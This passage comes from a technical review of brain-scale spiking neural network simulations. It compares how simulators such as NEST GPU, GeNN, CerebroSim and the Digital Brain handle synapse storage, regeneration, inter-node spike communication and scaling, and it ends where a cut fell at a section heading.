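The 32 V100s were 71 times faster than the single card in the ground state and 33 times faster in the metastable state. Per GPU, storing the synapses was about twice as fast as regenerating them in the ground state and no faster in the metastable state, when the network was more active. In the metastable state, the V100s also spent about half their time exchanging spikes, so the comparison probably understates how much regeneration slows the simulation. Storage is also getting easier. Each V100 had room for only one area, but by 2025 Golosio and colleagues could fit the whole stored model on eight A100s.

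If the Titan RTX result scales in proportion to the number of synapses, about 4,100 of these cards could run a network with 10¹⁴ synapses, whereas storing the synapses at 25.3 bytes each would take about 40,000 A100s. But the Titan RTX machine would run about 500 times slower than real time, even if its cards exchanged spikes instantly. Procedural connectivity removes the minimum machine size set by memory, but a fast simulation still needs many chips.

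Knight suggests building the method into neuromorphic chips, with circuits that generate the connections directly. This could make regeneration much faster.

### CerebroSim's two savings

When a network is spread over thousands of computers, the index that locates the synapses can itself take up too much memory. In a common format, every process (a running copy of the program, with its own share of the neurons) keeps an entry for each sending neuron in the network, even those that have no targets among the process's own neurons. For 86 billion neurons at 8 bytes per entry, this index would take up 688 gigabytes in each process. A node of LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer for which Feng and colleagues designed CerebroSim, has 576 gigabytes of memory for its 16 processes.

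CerebroSim's first memory saving is to keep entries only for neurons that have local targets. In a test on 144 nodes, this reduced memory use to 65.0% of the baseline. Other simulators had already tried to shrink the tables for neurons without local targets.

The second saving comes from regenerating the synapses, which reduced memory use to 21.8% of the baseline. Feng and colleagues derive the starting number from inputs that include the sender's number, the group of connections, the process and the network's seed. They also use the current time and the spike's time, so that the program regenerates only the synapses due to take effect in the current step.

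The memory that remains depends on how the network is wired. If N is the number of neurons in the whole network, α the share of them with at least one target in a given process, and E the number of synapses stored there, then:

Memory with the compressed index ∝ αN + E

Memory with regeneration as well ∝ αN

CerebroSim's model has a small α because most connections stay within one small block of brain tissue. In the fully random network that Golosio and colleagues used, α would be about 0.56 on all of Leonardo, so both savings would be smaller. The index would lose less than half of its entries, and the rest would still take up a lot of memory even with the synapses gone.

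The test covered only 0.78% of the model's brain regions. With more regions, a larger share of the index should be empty, so the first saving may be greater for a whole brain.

Feng and colleagues report that regeneration has a negligible effect on run time. Their generator uses the processor's matrix units to scramble bits into random numbers.

### What regeneration cannot store

A seed can reproduce only wiring that was generated by a rule. A connectome, the measured map of a particular brain's connections, has no such rule. Searching for a seed that happens to produce the right map would not work either, because 64-bit seeds can generate at most 1.8 × 10¹⁹ different networks, while there are about 10¹⁴¹⁰ ways to connect a single neuron to 1,000 of 10,000 possible targets.

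A simulator therefore has to store each synapse of a measured connectome individually. Identifying one target among 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, so the targets of 10¹⁴ synapses would need about 460 terabytes. El Capitan has room for that, along with the weights and delays, though nobody has mapped a human brain synapse by synapse. NEST GPU, however, builds its networks from rules each time it runs, and Golosio and colleagues list efficient loading of complete connectomes as future work.

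Regenerating a synapse restores its original weight, so the network loses whatever it had learned through plasticity. Tiddia and colleagues therefore consider procedural connectivity suitable only for static synapses. GeNN can simulate plasticity, but it has to store the synapses that change. CerebroSim's brain model has no plasticity because, according to Feng and colleagues, biological evidence is lacking on how to set it up across a whole brain.

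If learning changes only the weights, a program could in principle store just the weights and regenerate the targets. At 2 bytes each, 10¹⁴ weights would take 200 terabytes, about a sixth of the full 1.2 petabytes. A model in which only some regions learn could store the synapses of those regions and regenerate the rest. However, many plasticity rules require finding a neuron's incoming synapses, which would still take a second table or more computation.

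These remedies fail if learning also creates and removes synapses, because the targets then change as well. *A flexible framework for structural plasticity in GPU-accelerated sparse spiking neural networks* (2025) extends GeNN to handle such changes by storing synapses in a table with spare room in each row. A new synapse goes at the end of its sender's row. When the program deletes a synapse, it moves the last one in the row into the gap, which keeps the row compact without moving any others. This works on a single GPU, and Golosio and colleagues leave a version for many GPUs to future work.

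## Sending spikes between chips

A network of 10¹⁴ synapses needs thousands of chips, and many of its spikes have to travel from one chip to another. A cortical neuron reaches its thousands of targets through branches of its own output fibre, but chips have to share a few cables. CerebroSim's largest run used 18,432 of LineShine's nodes. Each node held about 4.7 million neurons and 5.4 billion synapses, and connected to the rest of the machine through eight network interfaces.

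The interfaces are fast enough to make up for much of this. A node's eight interfaces together carry 1.6 trillion bits, or 200 gigabytes, per second. In the worst case for the round-number brain, every synapse is on a different node from its sender and needs its own 4-byte copy of the spike. A real-time simulation would then produce 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes of traffic per second, or 65 gigabytes per node, about a third of what the node's interfaces can carry. But the traffic is still difficult to handle because the data comes in tiny pieces, with a new deadline every 0.1 milliseconds.

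### One spike, a thousand GPUs

NEST GPU sends a spike to each GPU once, and the receiving GPU distributes it to its own neurons. In the test network that Golosio and colleagues ran on 1,024 GPUs, each neuron has an average of 11,250 outgoing synapses, or about 11 per GPU. Sending a separate message for each synapse would therefore send the same information to each GPU about 11 times.

To do this, the receiving GPU keeps a stand-in for the remote sender, called an image neuron. The stand-in has no voltage and is only an index number, but it has outgoing synapses like a local neuron. Suppose neuron 500 on GPU A has targets on GPU B:

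1. Neuron 500 fires. GPU A looks it up in a table of all the GPUs that have a stand-in for it. The entry for GPU B gives position 37.
2. GPU A sends the number 37 to GPU B.
3. GPU B reads line 37 of its list for GPU A and finds that the stand-in is number 130,212.
4. GPU B delivers the spike through the synapses of number 130,212, as it would for one of its own neurons.

GPU A needs the position before the simulation starts. The two GPUs could compare lists during construction, but this takes a long time for large networks. In NEST GPU, both instead start a random number generator from a shared seed and use it only to choose the senders of connections from A to B, so they produce the same list without exchanging a message.

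During the simulation, the GPUs communicate through the Message Passing Interface (MPI), the standard software for sending data between the nodes of a supercomputer. NEST GPU can use MPI in two ways. In point-to-point exchange, each GPU sends every other GPU only the spikes that the receiver needs. This suits networks in which some groups of neurons are closely connected and others hardly at all. In collective exchange, each GPU in a group sends the same list of its spikes to all the others and ignores any spikes it receives that have no local targets. This works well for the test network, where almost every neuron has targets on every GPU.

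Golosio and colleagues used point-to-point exchange to simulate the 32-area model of the macaque visual cortex, with one area on each of 32 V100 GPUs. In the metastable state, the real-time factor was 15.0, compared with 16.0 for the previous version of the software, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Construction time fell much more, from 686.0 to 55.5 seconds, because the new version creates the connections directly in GPU memory instead of building them on the CPUs and copying them over. For a simulation of 10 biological seconds, the total time falls from about 14 minutes to less than three and a half.

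A real-time factor of 15 means that each 0.1-millisecond step takes 1.5 milliseconds. In the earlier version, Tiddia and colleagues found that exchanging spikes took about half of each step, or 0.8 milliseconds. On conventional processors, the exchange took 62% of the time.

The exchanges take longer than the amount of data can explain. If the neurons fire 3 times per second on average, each GPU has about 40 spikes to send per step, or 160 bytes at 4 bytes per spike. A 100-gigabit link like those in this cluster could send that to all 31 other GPUs in less than half a microsecond. Some of the remaining time is spent moving spikes between each GPU and its conventional processor, because NEST GPU doesn't yet send data directly between GPUs. The measured exchange time also includes waiting for GPUs that haven't finished the step.

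### Waiting for the slowest node

On conventional supercomputers, processes spend most of the exchange time waiting. Lober, Diesmann and Kunkel (2026), in *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks*, made all the processes stop at a barrier just before each exchange and found that they waited there far longer than the transfer took. Standard MPI tests, which send messages of the same size without running a simulation, confirmed that neither bandwidth nor latency was the main problem.

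A simple model explains why the waiting adds up. Suppose the computing time for one step has an average of µ and a standard deviation of σ. With M nodes, each step lasts as long as the slowest node takes, which is µ + ξσ on average. The factor ξ grows slowly with M and is about 2.6 for 128 nodes. If the nodes compute D steps before each exchange, a node that is slow in one step may be fast in another, and the differences partly cancel. The standard deviation of the total is then √D · σ instead of D · σ, so:

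Average waiting time per step = ξσ / √D

Exchanging spikes every ten steps instead of every step should therefore reduce the waiting by 68%.

The nodes can put off an exchange only if no spike is due to take effect on another node in the meantime. The distances between brain areas help, because spikes take time to cross them. In the macaque, spikes travel between visual areas at about 3.5 metres per second, or 3.5 millimetres per millisecond, and areas can be several centimetres apart. Within an area, the shortest delays in the model are 0.1 milliseconds.

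NEST normally assigns neurons to the nodes in turn. This gives every node a similar amount of work, but it puts close neighbours on different nodes, so all the nodes have to exchange spikes every 0.1 milliseconds. Lober and colleagues placed each brain area on a single node and set the shortest delay between areas to 1 millisecond, so the nodes needed a global exchange only every tenth step. Each spike still takes effect at the right time because the message includes the step in which the neuron fired.

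The first test used a simplified network of 128 equal areas with 130,000 neurons each, on 128 nodes. The real-time factor fell from 22.7 to 15.7. Waiting time fell by 48%, less than the model predicts, because slow nodes often stayed slow for thousands of steps, and these differences did not average out. Transfers took 76% less time because sending one large message is faster than sending ten small ones. Spike delivery within each node was also 25% faster, because more of a neuron's targets were next to one another in memory.

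Real brain areas differ in size, which reduces the benefit. In the macaque model, the primary visual cortex has 53% more neurons than the average area, and the other nodes have to wait for the one that simulates it. On the German supercomputer JURECA-DC, the new method still gave a 42% speed-up. On SuperMUC-NG, whose nodes have fewer cores, it was about as fast as the old one. Both tests used the steady ground state. The metastable state has bursts of synchronous spikes, which would probably make the work more uneven.

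The size of the human cortex is a further problem. With 16 billion neurons in around a hundred areas, an average area would have about 160 million neurons and, at 7,000 synapses per neuron, 1.1 trillion synapses. Storing one area would take more than 400 A100 GPUs at NEST GPU's 25.3 bytes per synapse, so neighbouring neurons, which have short delays between them, would again be on different chips. Lober and colleagues propose giving each area a group of nodes that exchange spikes frequently among themselves and less often with other groups, but they have not yet tested this.

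Routine software improvements can help about as much. *Continuous benchmarking* (2026) found that version 3.8 of NEST completes the macaque model 37% faster than version 3.5. Between the two versions, the developers made each process collect all its outgoing spikes in a single buffer, so its threads wait for one another less often.

### Messages of 357 bytes

At whole-brain scale, small messages become a problem in themselves. CerebroSim's largest run used 294,912 processes, 16 on each node. Feng and colleagues report that each process sent spikes to about 19,000 others on average, and some to as many as 92,000. The average message was only 357 bytes.

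Every message has the same fixed overhead, so a network link comes close to its full speed only with packets of about 4 to 8 kilobytes. A 357-byte message uses about 4.4% as much of the link's bandwidth as an 8-kilobyte packet. At that efficiency, a LineShine node could send less than 9 gigabytes per second out of a possible 200, and the round-number brain needs 65 in the worst case.

CerebroSim makes the messages larger by sending them through intermediate processes. It arranges the processes in a virtual grid, usually three-dimensional, and each process communicates directly only with those in line with it along one of the grid's axes. For example, 294,912 processes could form a 64 × 64 × 72 grid. Each process would have 63 + 63 + 71 = 197 direct partners, and any message could reach its destination in at most three hops.

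When a process has spikes for 500 distant destinations and the routes to all of them begin with the same neighbour, it sends that neighbour one large packet. The neighbour takes out the spikes for its own neurons, combines the rest with other traffic going the same way and passes them on. The data travels further and some processes handle spikes meant for others, but the network carries far fewer tiny packets. In the tests, three-dimensional grids were 10% to 94% faster than the other layouts, which included two- and four-dimensional grids.

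The program also exploits synaptic delays. In the largest run, a message had 75.7 steps on average before its spikes took effect, although the shortest delay was one step. In each step, CerebroSim first sends the spikes that other processes need immediately. It then uses any spare capacity to send spikes that are due later, and slows down if too many packets are waiting. The receiving process holds early spikes until the correct step. Most communication can therefore happen while the processors are computing.

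With this method, the whole simulation ran 59% to 262% faster than with MPI's collective exchange. The gain was this large partly because collective exchange is a poor match for a network with mostly local connections. Every process received the spikes of all the others and had to discard those it didn't need. Like CerebroSim, the Digital Brain, an earlier simulation with 86 billion neurons, used the brain's structure to reduce traffic. It divided its network among GPUs to limit the messages between them.

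Communication between nodes adds no running time if it overlaps with computation that takes at least as long. Feng and colleagues tested this with half of the brain model. When they increased the number of nodes from 2,304 to 9,216, the simulation kept 93% of the ideal speed-up. At 18,432 nodes this fell to 71%, because each node had too little computation left to cover the time its messages took.

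### Running ahead and correcting mistakes

Another approach lets processes continue before they have received all their spikes. *OACM* (Feng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presented an optimistic asynchronous method, in which each process continues as if no missing spike will change its results, and corrects them if one does.

Suppose a neuron fires in step 100, and its spike should affect a target on another node in step 105. If the message arrives by step 105, the simulation continues normally. If it arrives when the target's process has reached step 108, the process restores the target's saved state from step 104, adds the missing input and recalculates the following steps. It recalculates only the neurons that received a late spike.

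The correction may change whether the target fired. If the target should have fired but did not, the process sends the missing spike. If it fired by mistake, the process sends an "anti-spike", which subtracts the earlier input from the neurons that received it. These corrections can also arrive late and cause further recalculation on other nodes. To stop errors from spreading too far, all the processes synchronise every 20 steps, or 2 milliseconds of biological time. With longer intervals, the extra recalculation cancelled out the time saved. The method also needs memory to store every neuron's recent states.

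The test network was a model of the marmoset cortex with 9.7 million neurons, 37 billion synapses and 116 areas. On 116 nodes, the new method was 1.4 times faster than CORTEX, the simulator it is built on. On 174 nodes, it was 22.6 times faster than NEST, but that ratio overstates the new method's advantage because NEST slowed down as nodes were added, from 72 seconds on 58 nodes to 295 seconds on 174. The new method took 18 seconds on 58 nodes and 13 seconds on 174. NEST's best time was therefore about 5.5 times as long as the new method's.

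The 13-second run covered 1.5 seconds of biological time, so its real-time factor was about 8.7. Tripling the number of nodes from 58 to 174 had made the simulation only 1.4 times faster. On the small Potjans–Diesmann model, the method was at most 1.1 times as fast as CORTEX. Its speed relative to CORTEX fell with more nodes, since almost every process in that model has to communicate with every other.

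### The time available for each exchange

Better software cannot remove latency, the delay before a message arrives. A simulation running in real time has 100 microseconds for each 0.1-millisecond step, and one running ten times faster has 10. Computation and communication together have to fit into this time, unless they overlap.

On LineShine, a single-hop message takes 1.07 microseconds. Before the 18,432 nodes in CerebroSim's largest run can start the next step together, each must receive confirmation that the others have finished. If every node contacts one other node at a time, the number of nodes the information has reached can at most double in each round, so reaching them all takes 15 rounds, or about 16 microseconds. Contacting eight nodes at once would reduce this to five rounds and about 5 microseconds. Both times are minimums, because many messages need more than one hop and the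 software adds delays. Real time therefore looks possible, but at ten times real-time speed, synchronisation alone could take half or more of the time available for each step.

Longer delays between chips relax this limit, because the nodes can compute several steps between exchanges.

| Shortest delay between nodes | Exchanges per biological second | Time for each exchange interval in real time | At ten times real time |
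|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 10,000 | 100 µs | 10 µs |
| 1 ms | 1,000 | 1,000 µs | 100 µs |
| 5 ms | 200 | 5,000 µs | 500 µs |

If a simulator exchanges all spikes together, the shortest delay between nodes, rather than the average, determines how often it must do so. A few neurons on different nodes with very short delays between them can force the whole machine to exchange spikes in every step. CerebroSim partly avoids this by sending only the urgent spikes immediately, and the optimistic method avoids it by allowing some spikes to arrive late.

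Current simulations of several brain areas still take much longer per step than the latency limit. The macaque model on 32 V100s takes 1,500 microseconds per step, 15 times as long as real time allows. Lober and colleagues expect conventional supercomputers to remain suitable for large brain models as long as computation takes most of the time. They think that if nodes become much faster, communication may become the main limit again and require new kinds of network hardware.

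### Links improve more slowly than chips

Past hardware trends support that concern. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, estimated that over the previous 20 years, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware grew threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold.

| | Growth in two years | In ten years | In twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
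| Arithmetic | 3× | 243× | 59,000× |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6× | 10× | 110× |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1.4× | 5× | 29× |

Brain simulation gains little from the first row, since spike delivery depends mainly on memory. But memory bandwidth also doubles relative to interconnect bandwidth about every ten years. If these trends continue, communication will take up a growing share of the run time unless programmers send less data or overlap the transfers with computation.

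The measurements by Lober and colleagues show that link bandwidth is only part of the problem today. Even with the same links, faster memory would shorten the computing phase and probably the waits it causes. None of the growth rates covers latency, which limits how often the chips can synchronise.

### Traversed edges per second

FLOP/s are a poor measure of communication, so AI Impacts compared brains and computers by traversed edges per second (TEPS). A computer's TEPS is the number of connections a program follows each second while searching a large network, or graph. Graph500, a ranking of supercomputers, uses a breadth-first search, which visits all the neighbours of a starting point, then their neighbours, and so on. For the brain, AI Impacts counted each spike that passes through a synapse as one traversed edge, so TEPS corresponds to synaptic events per second.

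AI Impacts estimated in 2015 that a human brain performs between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The range comes from different assumptions about how many synapses the brain has and how often neurons fire. The fastest supercomputer on the list AI Impacts used reached about 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, slightly more than the low estimate.

Computers have since come close to the top of the range. NVIDIA reports that a cluster of 8,192 H100 GPUs reached 4.1 × 10¹⁴ TEPS and ranked first on the November 2025 Graph500 list. This is about 18 times the earlier record and more than the 3 × 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second of the round-number brain. The best result grew about 1.7-fold every two years over the eleven years between the two lists, much closer to the growth of memory bandwidth than to that of arithmetic.

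The result is good evidence that a large GPU cluster can follow connections at a brain-like rate, but a graph search is easier than a brain simulation. The graph had 35 trillion edges, about a third of the round figure used here for the brain's synapses. At the reported speed, a search takes around 85 milliseconds and only a small number of rounds, because the points in such a graph are only a few connections apart. A simulation running in real time would have to complete 850 steps in that time.

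The search also uses no synaptic weights or delays, and it visits each point only once. Fast programs skip many edges that lead to points they have already found, but the benchmark still counts those edges. A spiking network has to deliver a spike to all of a neuron's targets every time that neuron fires.

The Graph500 results also suggest how much speed is lost when a problem spreads over many chips. The 8,192 GPUs averaged 50 billion TEPS each. On Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025) list for small graphs, which ranks machines by energy efficiency, a single computer at Hunan University reached 1,845 billion, about 37 times as much. That computer had the advantage of keeping its whole search on one machine, but communication may not account for the whole gap, because the hardware was different and the graph had only 67 million points, about 33,000 times fewer than the GPU cluster's.

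## Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain

In 2012, IBM researchers simulated a network with six times as many neurons as a human brain. Since then, researchers have tried to make brain-sized networks faster, give each neuron more synapses, and base the wiring on real brains.

### Record runs from 2009 to 2020

| Year | Run | Neurons | Synapses | Time step | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
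| 2009 | IBM, cat-sized cortex | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | 0.1 ms | 643 per spike per second |
| 2012 | IBM Compass, first run | 65 billion | 16 trillion | 1 ms | 388 |
| 2012 | IBM Compass, second run | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1 ms | 1,542 |
| 2014 | K computer, cortex | 1.9 billion | 11.1 trillion | 0.1 ms | 2,482 |
| 2019 | K computer, cortex | 6.0 billion | 24.5 trillion | 0.1 ms | 322 |
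| 2020 | K computer, cerebellum | 68 billion | not listed | 0.1 ms | 416 |

Most of these figures come from a survey by Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *Digital Twin Brain*. The K computer was a Japanese supercomputer with over 80,000 conventional processors.

IBM divided the slowdown of its 2009 run by the average firing rate. The survey lists a rate of 19.1 spikes per second, so the simulation would have been about 12,000 times slower than real time if run time grew in proportion to the rate. The Register's *IBM lab builds computerized cat brain* (2009) gives a slowdown of 100 to 1,000 times, from a blog post by Dharmendra Modha, who managed IBM's project. That range is consistent with IBM's adjusted figure only if the neurons fired less than about 1.6 times per second. Memory was already a limit. The runs used all the supercomputer's memory, according to Berkeley Lab's *First Full-Scale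 Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*. The machine had 144 terabytes, or about 16 bytes per synapse.

Compass is a program that simulates TrueNorth, a brain-inspired chip that IBM was then designing. *10^14* (Wong, Preissl and colleagues, 2012) reports the larger of the two runs, which simulated 2.08 billion of the chip's cores on 98,304 computers. Each core had about 250 neurons and 66,000 synapses, or only about 260 synapses per neuron. The run took nearly 13 minutes to simulate half a second of activity. Its 137 trillion synapses met a target of 10¹⁴ set by DARPA, the US military research agency that paid for the work. Wong and colleagues state that they had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain.

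The cerebellum run shows that neuron count is a poor measure of a simulation's size. The survey gives an average of 85 synapses per neuron in the cerebellum, or about 6 trillion synapses for 68 billion neurons. The 2019 cortex run had less than a tenth as many neurons but four times as many synapses.

### The Digital Brain

Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, describe the Digital Brain in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*. The network, based on scans of a living person, had 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and ran on 14,012 GPUs. The final version of the paper appeared in Nature Computational Science in December 2024.

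The scans show the brain of Jianfeng Feng, one of the project's leaders. They divide it into 23,863 voxels, which are cubes three millimetres wide. Each voxel receives neurons in proportion to its volume of grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the cell bodies. Another type of scan tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, which indicates how strongly two voxels are connected. The program chooses individual connections at random to match these strengths. The scans cannot show in which direction a fibre carries signals or which neuron connects to which.

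#### How many synapses it has

Lu and colleagues limited the number of connections because of the memory and communication they require. On average, a simulated neuron in the cortex receives 1,000 inputs and one in the cerebellum receives 100.

| | Neurons | Inputs per neuron | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex | 16.3 billion | 1,000 | 16.3 trillion |
| Cerebellum | 69.0 billion | 100 | 6.9 trillion |
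| Rest of the brain | 0.7 billion | up to 1,000 | 0.7 trillion |
| Total | 86 billion | about 280 | 23.9 trillion |

The published total is 47.8 trillion synapses, exactly twice as many, probably because the model gives each connection two weights, one for a fast effect on the target neuron and one for a slow effect. The paper's total of 49.52 trillion parameters supports this explanation, since it equals 47.8 trillion weights plus 20 properties for each of the 86 billion neurons. If each connection counts as one synapse, the network has about a quarter as many synapses as the round-number brain.

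It is less clear how the program stores the synapses. Golosio and colleagues write that the Digital Brain does not store information about individual synapses, but the project's own papers describe a table with an entry for every connection. Each entry lists the sender, the target, the sender's GPU and the two weights. In the number formats given, an entry takes 18 bytes, so 23.9 trillion entries would need 430 terabytes.

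The GPUs have only 224 terabytes of memory in total, so the full run must have used a more compact format, kept part of the table in the 448 terabytes attached to the conventional processors, or not stored every connection. The papers contradict Golosio and colleagues on the design of the program, but the memory figures leave some doubt about the largest run.

#### Dividing the brain among GPUs

A simple way to distribute the network is to fill one GPU with neurons, then the next, until all have a place. This creates very uneven traffic, because some parts of the brain have many more connections than others. The Digital Brain's partitioning algorithm looks for an arrangement that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

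F = max over j of Σᵢ Dᵢⱼ

Here Dᵢⱼ is the traffic from GPU i to GPU j. The sum is the total traffic that GPU j receives, and F is the largest such total for any GPU. The algorithm tries to place neurons that exchange many spikes on the same GPU, as far as memory allows. Compared with the simple method, this cut the highest traffic between GPUs by up to about half.

A second method reduces the number of separate messages. The program sorts the GPUs into groups with heavy internal traffic, and GPUs in the same group communicate directly. A spike for another group first goes to a bridge GPU in the sender's own group, which combines it with other spikes and passes them on. According to Lu and colleagues, the number of links per GPU falls to roughly the square root of the original number. For 14,012 GPUs, the square root is about 118.

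The team also tested how much the brain's wiring slows the simulation. It simulated 15 billion neurons with 100 inputs each on 1,000 GPUs, once with the scanned structure and once with an artificial one in which every voxel connected to only two neighbours. The artificial network ran significantly faster. This helps explain why random or highly regular test networks can mislead researchers about how fast a brain model will run.

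#### Speed and accuracy

Lu and colleagues measured the speed at three average firing rates, with time steps of 1 millisecond. The last two columns of the table are estimates that assume 23.9 trillion connections and the same firing rate throughout the brain.

| Spikes per neuron per second | Real-time factor | Events per biological second | Events per second of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 65 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 2.6 × 10¹² |
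| 15 | 78.8 | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 4.5 × 10¹² |
| 30 | 118.8 | 7.2 × 10¹⁴ | 6.0 × 10¹² |

The firing rate more than quadruples from the first row to the last, but the run time less than doubles. Much of the run time must therefore go to work that does not depend on the number of spikes, such as updating neurons and starting messages. A straight line through the first two rows suggests that a silent network would still take about 53 seconds to simulate one second of biological time.

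To simulate the round-number brain in real time, the machine would have to process 50 to 120 times as many events per second. It would also need more memory. Lu and colleagues estimate that ten times as many synapses per neuron would require about nine times as many of the same GPUs, or some 126,000. That network would have about 2,800 synapses per neuron, fewer than the Potjans–Diesmann model has.

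To check the program, the team placed a small, separate network inside the large one and also ran the small one on a conventional processor. The spikes matched to the millisecond over one second of activity. This shows that the GPUs carried out the method correctly, but not that the method is accurate enough. In another test, with 1,000 neurons, voltages computed in steps of 1 millisecond differed by around 5% within a second from those computed in steps a thousand times shorter. The errors tend to grow in longer runs. Lu and colleagues accept these errors because they compare the model with brain scans taken every 0.8 seconds, which cannot show individual spikes.

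The model also leaves out synaptic delays and learning. Some other simulators use slow connections to postpone messages, but this program cannot because it has no delays of different lengths.

#### Comparison with brain scans

The scans measure changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of large groups of neurons. In the resting brain, the simulated and measured signals had an average correlation of 0.93. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the team had adjusted the model's synapse strengths to match those same signals.

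In a second, harder experiment, one of the paper's authors lay in a scanner and rated how pleasant a series of pictures was. The researchers fitted the input to the model's primary visual cortex to the recording and let the rest of the model respond. The average correlation between simulated and recorded activity across the brain was 0.53. A statistical model trained on the real brain's activity then predicted the ratings from the simulated activity, with a correlation of 0.575. The evidence comes from one person and 30 pictures.

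The fitting used a much smaller network of 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each. Lu and colleagues report that larger networks with the same structure gave highly consistent signals, so the match with the scans is not evidence that a model needs 86 billion neurons.

### A human cortex on JUPITER

Golosio and colleagues aimed for fewer neurons but many more synapses per neuron. Their projected network for JUPITER has 20 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, or 5,000 per neuron. The largest network they ran, on 1,024 of Leonardo's GPUs, had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, about 1% and 3% of the projected numbers.

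The computing centre's rules did not allow larger runs, so the figures for larger networks come from the tests in which four GPUs each built only its own share of the network. These tests cover memory and construction time, but they give no evidence of how fast a full simulation would run, because no spikes travel in them. Construction would take about a minute and a half for all of Leonardo. The JUPITER figure is even less direct, because it comes from applying the Leonardo results to JUPITER's published specifications.

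Press reports differed on this result. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, wrote that the team had demonstrated a network on JUPITER that matched the cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, but the paper contains no such run. Hackaday's *The Challenges Of Simulating A Human Brain On A Supercomputer* correctly described the figure for Leonardo as a conclusion about what the machine could simulate.

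Even a successful run might simulate far fewer synapses than the human cortex has. Golosio and colleagues estimate that the 35 trillion synapses Leonardo could hold are about 10% of those in the cortex. That implies a total of about 350 trillion, and the JUPITER network would have less than a third of them.

Tangermann quotes Markus Diesmann, who leads the JUPITER project, as saying that large networks can do "qualitatively different things than small ones". Thomas Nowotny, one of the developers of GeNN, says that simulations the size of a brain may be possible but would not be simulations of the brain.

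### CerebroSim

In September 2026, Feng and colleagues reported the largest run with a human brain's structure. CerebroSim simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes. Like the Digital Brain, it uses scans to set how many neurons each voxel has and how strongly the voxels connect. It has about 16 billion neurons in the cortex and 70 billion in the rest of the brain.

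| | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass, second run | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 260 | 1,542 |
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 23.9 trillion | 280 | 65 to 118.8 |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,160 | not reported |

CerebroSim has four times as many synapses per neuron as the other two, and it includes synaptic delays, which the Digital Brain lacks. Feng and colleagues do not state the time step, but it seems to be 0.1 milliseconds, judging from the delays. The average message had 75.7 steps before its spikes took effect, which is a plausible 7.6 milliseconds at that time step but would be 76 milliseconds at 1 millisecond per step, much too long for an average.

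#### How well it scales

The whole-brain model needs at least 4,608 nodes to fit into memory. On four times as many nodes (18,432), the simulation ran almost 3.8 times faster, which is 94% of the ideal speed-up. It scales much better than the small Potjans–Diesmann model does on a cluster, because each node still has millions of neurons to update while its messages travel.

Feng and colleagues also tested weak scaling, starting with 144 nodes and enlarging the model along with the machine. On 18,432 nodes, the efficiency was 91%, or 77% when they included the time to start and finish the run. The methods for saving memory and combining spikes into larger messages made these results possible.

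The run performed 24.44 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, only 1.1% of the nodes' peak, which is the rate they would reach with every arithmetic unit busy. A program can scale well even at a low percentage of peak, because scaling measures how its performance compares with its own performance on fewer nodes.

#### The missing real-time factor

In the weak-scaling tests, computation took 2,867 to 2,930 seconds, not counting communication that the program could not run at the same time. Feng and colleagues do not state how much biological time this covered. The simulation was about 2,900 times slower than real time if it covered one second, or about 50 times slower if it covered one minute.

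At the sustained rate, the computer would carry out about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations in 2,900 seconds, but converting this into biological time would require knowing how many operations the program counts for each neuron update, synaptic event and random number. The scaling results do not show how fast the simulation runs either, since a very slow simulation can scale almost perfectly. CerebroSim is therefore good evidence that a current supercomputer can hold and run a network of this size, but it does not show how close such a network is to real time.

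The evidence that the network behaves like a brain is also thin. Feng and colleagues simulated a normal brain and an epileptic one, and showed the spikes of 5,638 neurons from four voxels in each. In the epileptic version, excitatory neurons in some layers fire in irregular clusters, while activity in the normal version is steadier. They do not compare these patterns statistically with recordings or with the output of another simulator, and they acknowledge that the output of spiking simulations does not yet match brain scans well.

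### GPUs are not essential

Of the three largest networks, only the Digital Brain ran on GPUs. Compass and the K computer simulations used conventional processors, as did a more detailed simulation of a mouse's cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. CerebroSim's largest run used 11.2 million cores on LineShine, whose nodes each have two 304-core processors. All these machines have thousands of nodes that work at the same time, enough memory to hold the network, and fast links between the nodes.

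LineShine's processors use some ideas from GPUs. Each has 32 gigabytes of memory in the same package, which it can read at about 4 trillion bytes per second, slightly faster than an H100 reads its own. Another 256 gigabytes of slower memory hold data the program needs less urgently. Feng and colleagues sped up spike delivery by moving the synapses and their index into the fast memory. The processors also have vector and matrix units, which apply one instruction to many numbers.

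GPUs still reduce the number of machines needed. Lu and colleagues compared one of their GPUs with a 32-core processor from the same cluster, using networks of 2 to 5 million neurons. In most tests, the Digital Brain on the GPU ran about ten times faster than NEST on the conventional processor, and the GPU's peak arithmetic speed is also about ten times higher. Part of the difference may come from the software, since the two programs build their networks differently.

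A comparison with the K computer is rougher. A 2019 cortex simulation on that machine used 63,504 nodes and delivered about 3 × 10¹¹ synaptic events per second of computing. The Digital Brain delivered more than eight times as many with 3,503 nodes, each with four GPUs. But its time steps were ten times longer, which saved many neuron updates, and its hardware was several years newer.

Nor does a brain-sized simulation depend on CUDA. The Fudan team compiled its GPU code with ROCm, the equivalent software from NVIDIA's competitor AMD.

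### Power compared with a brain

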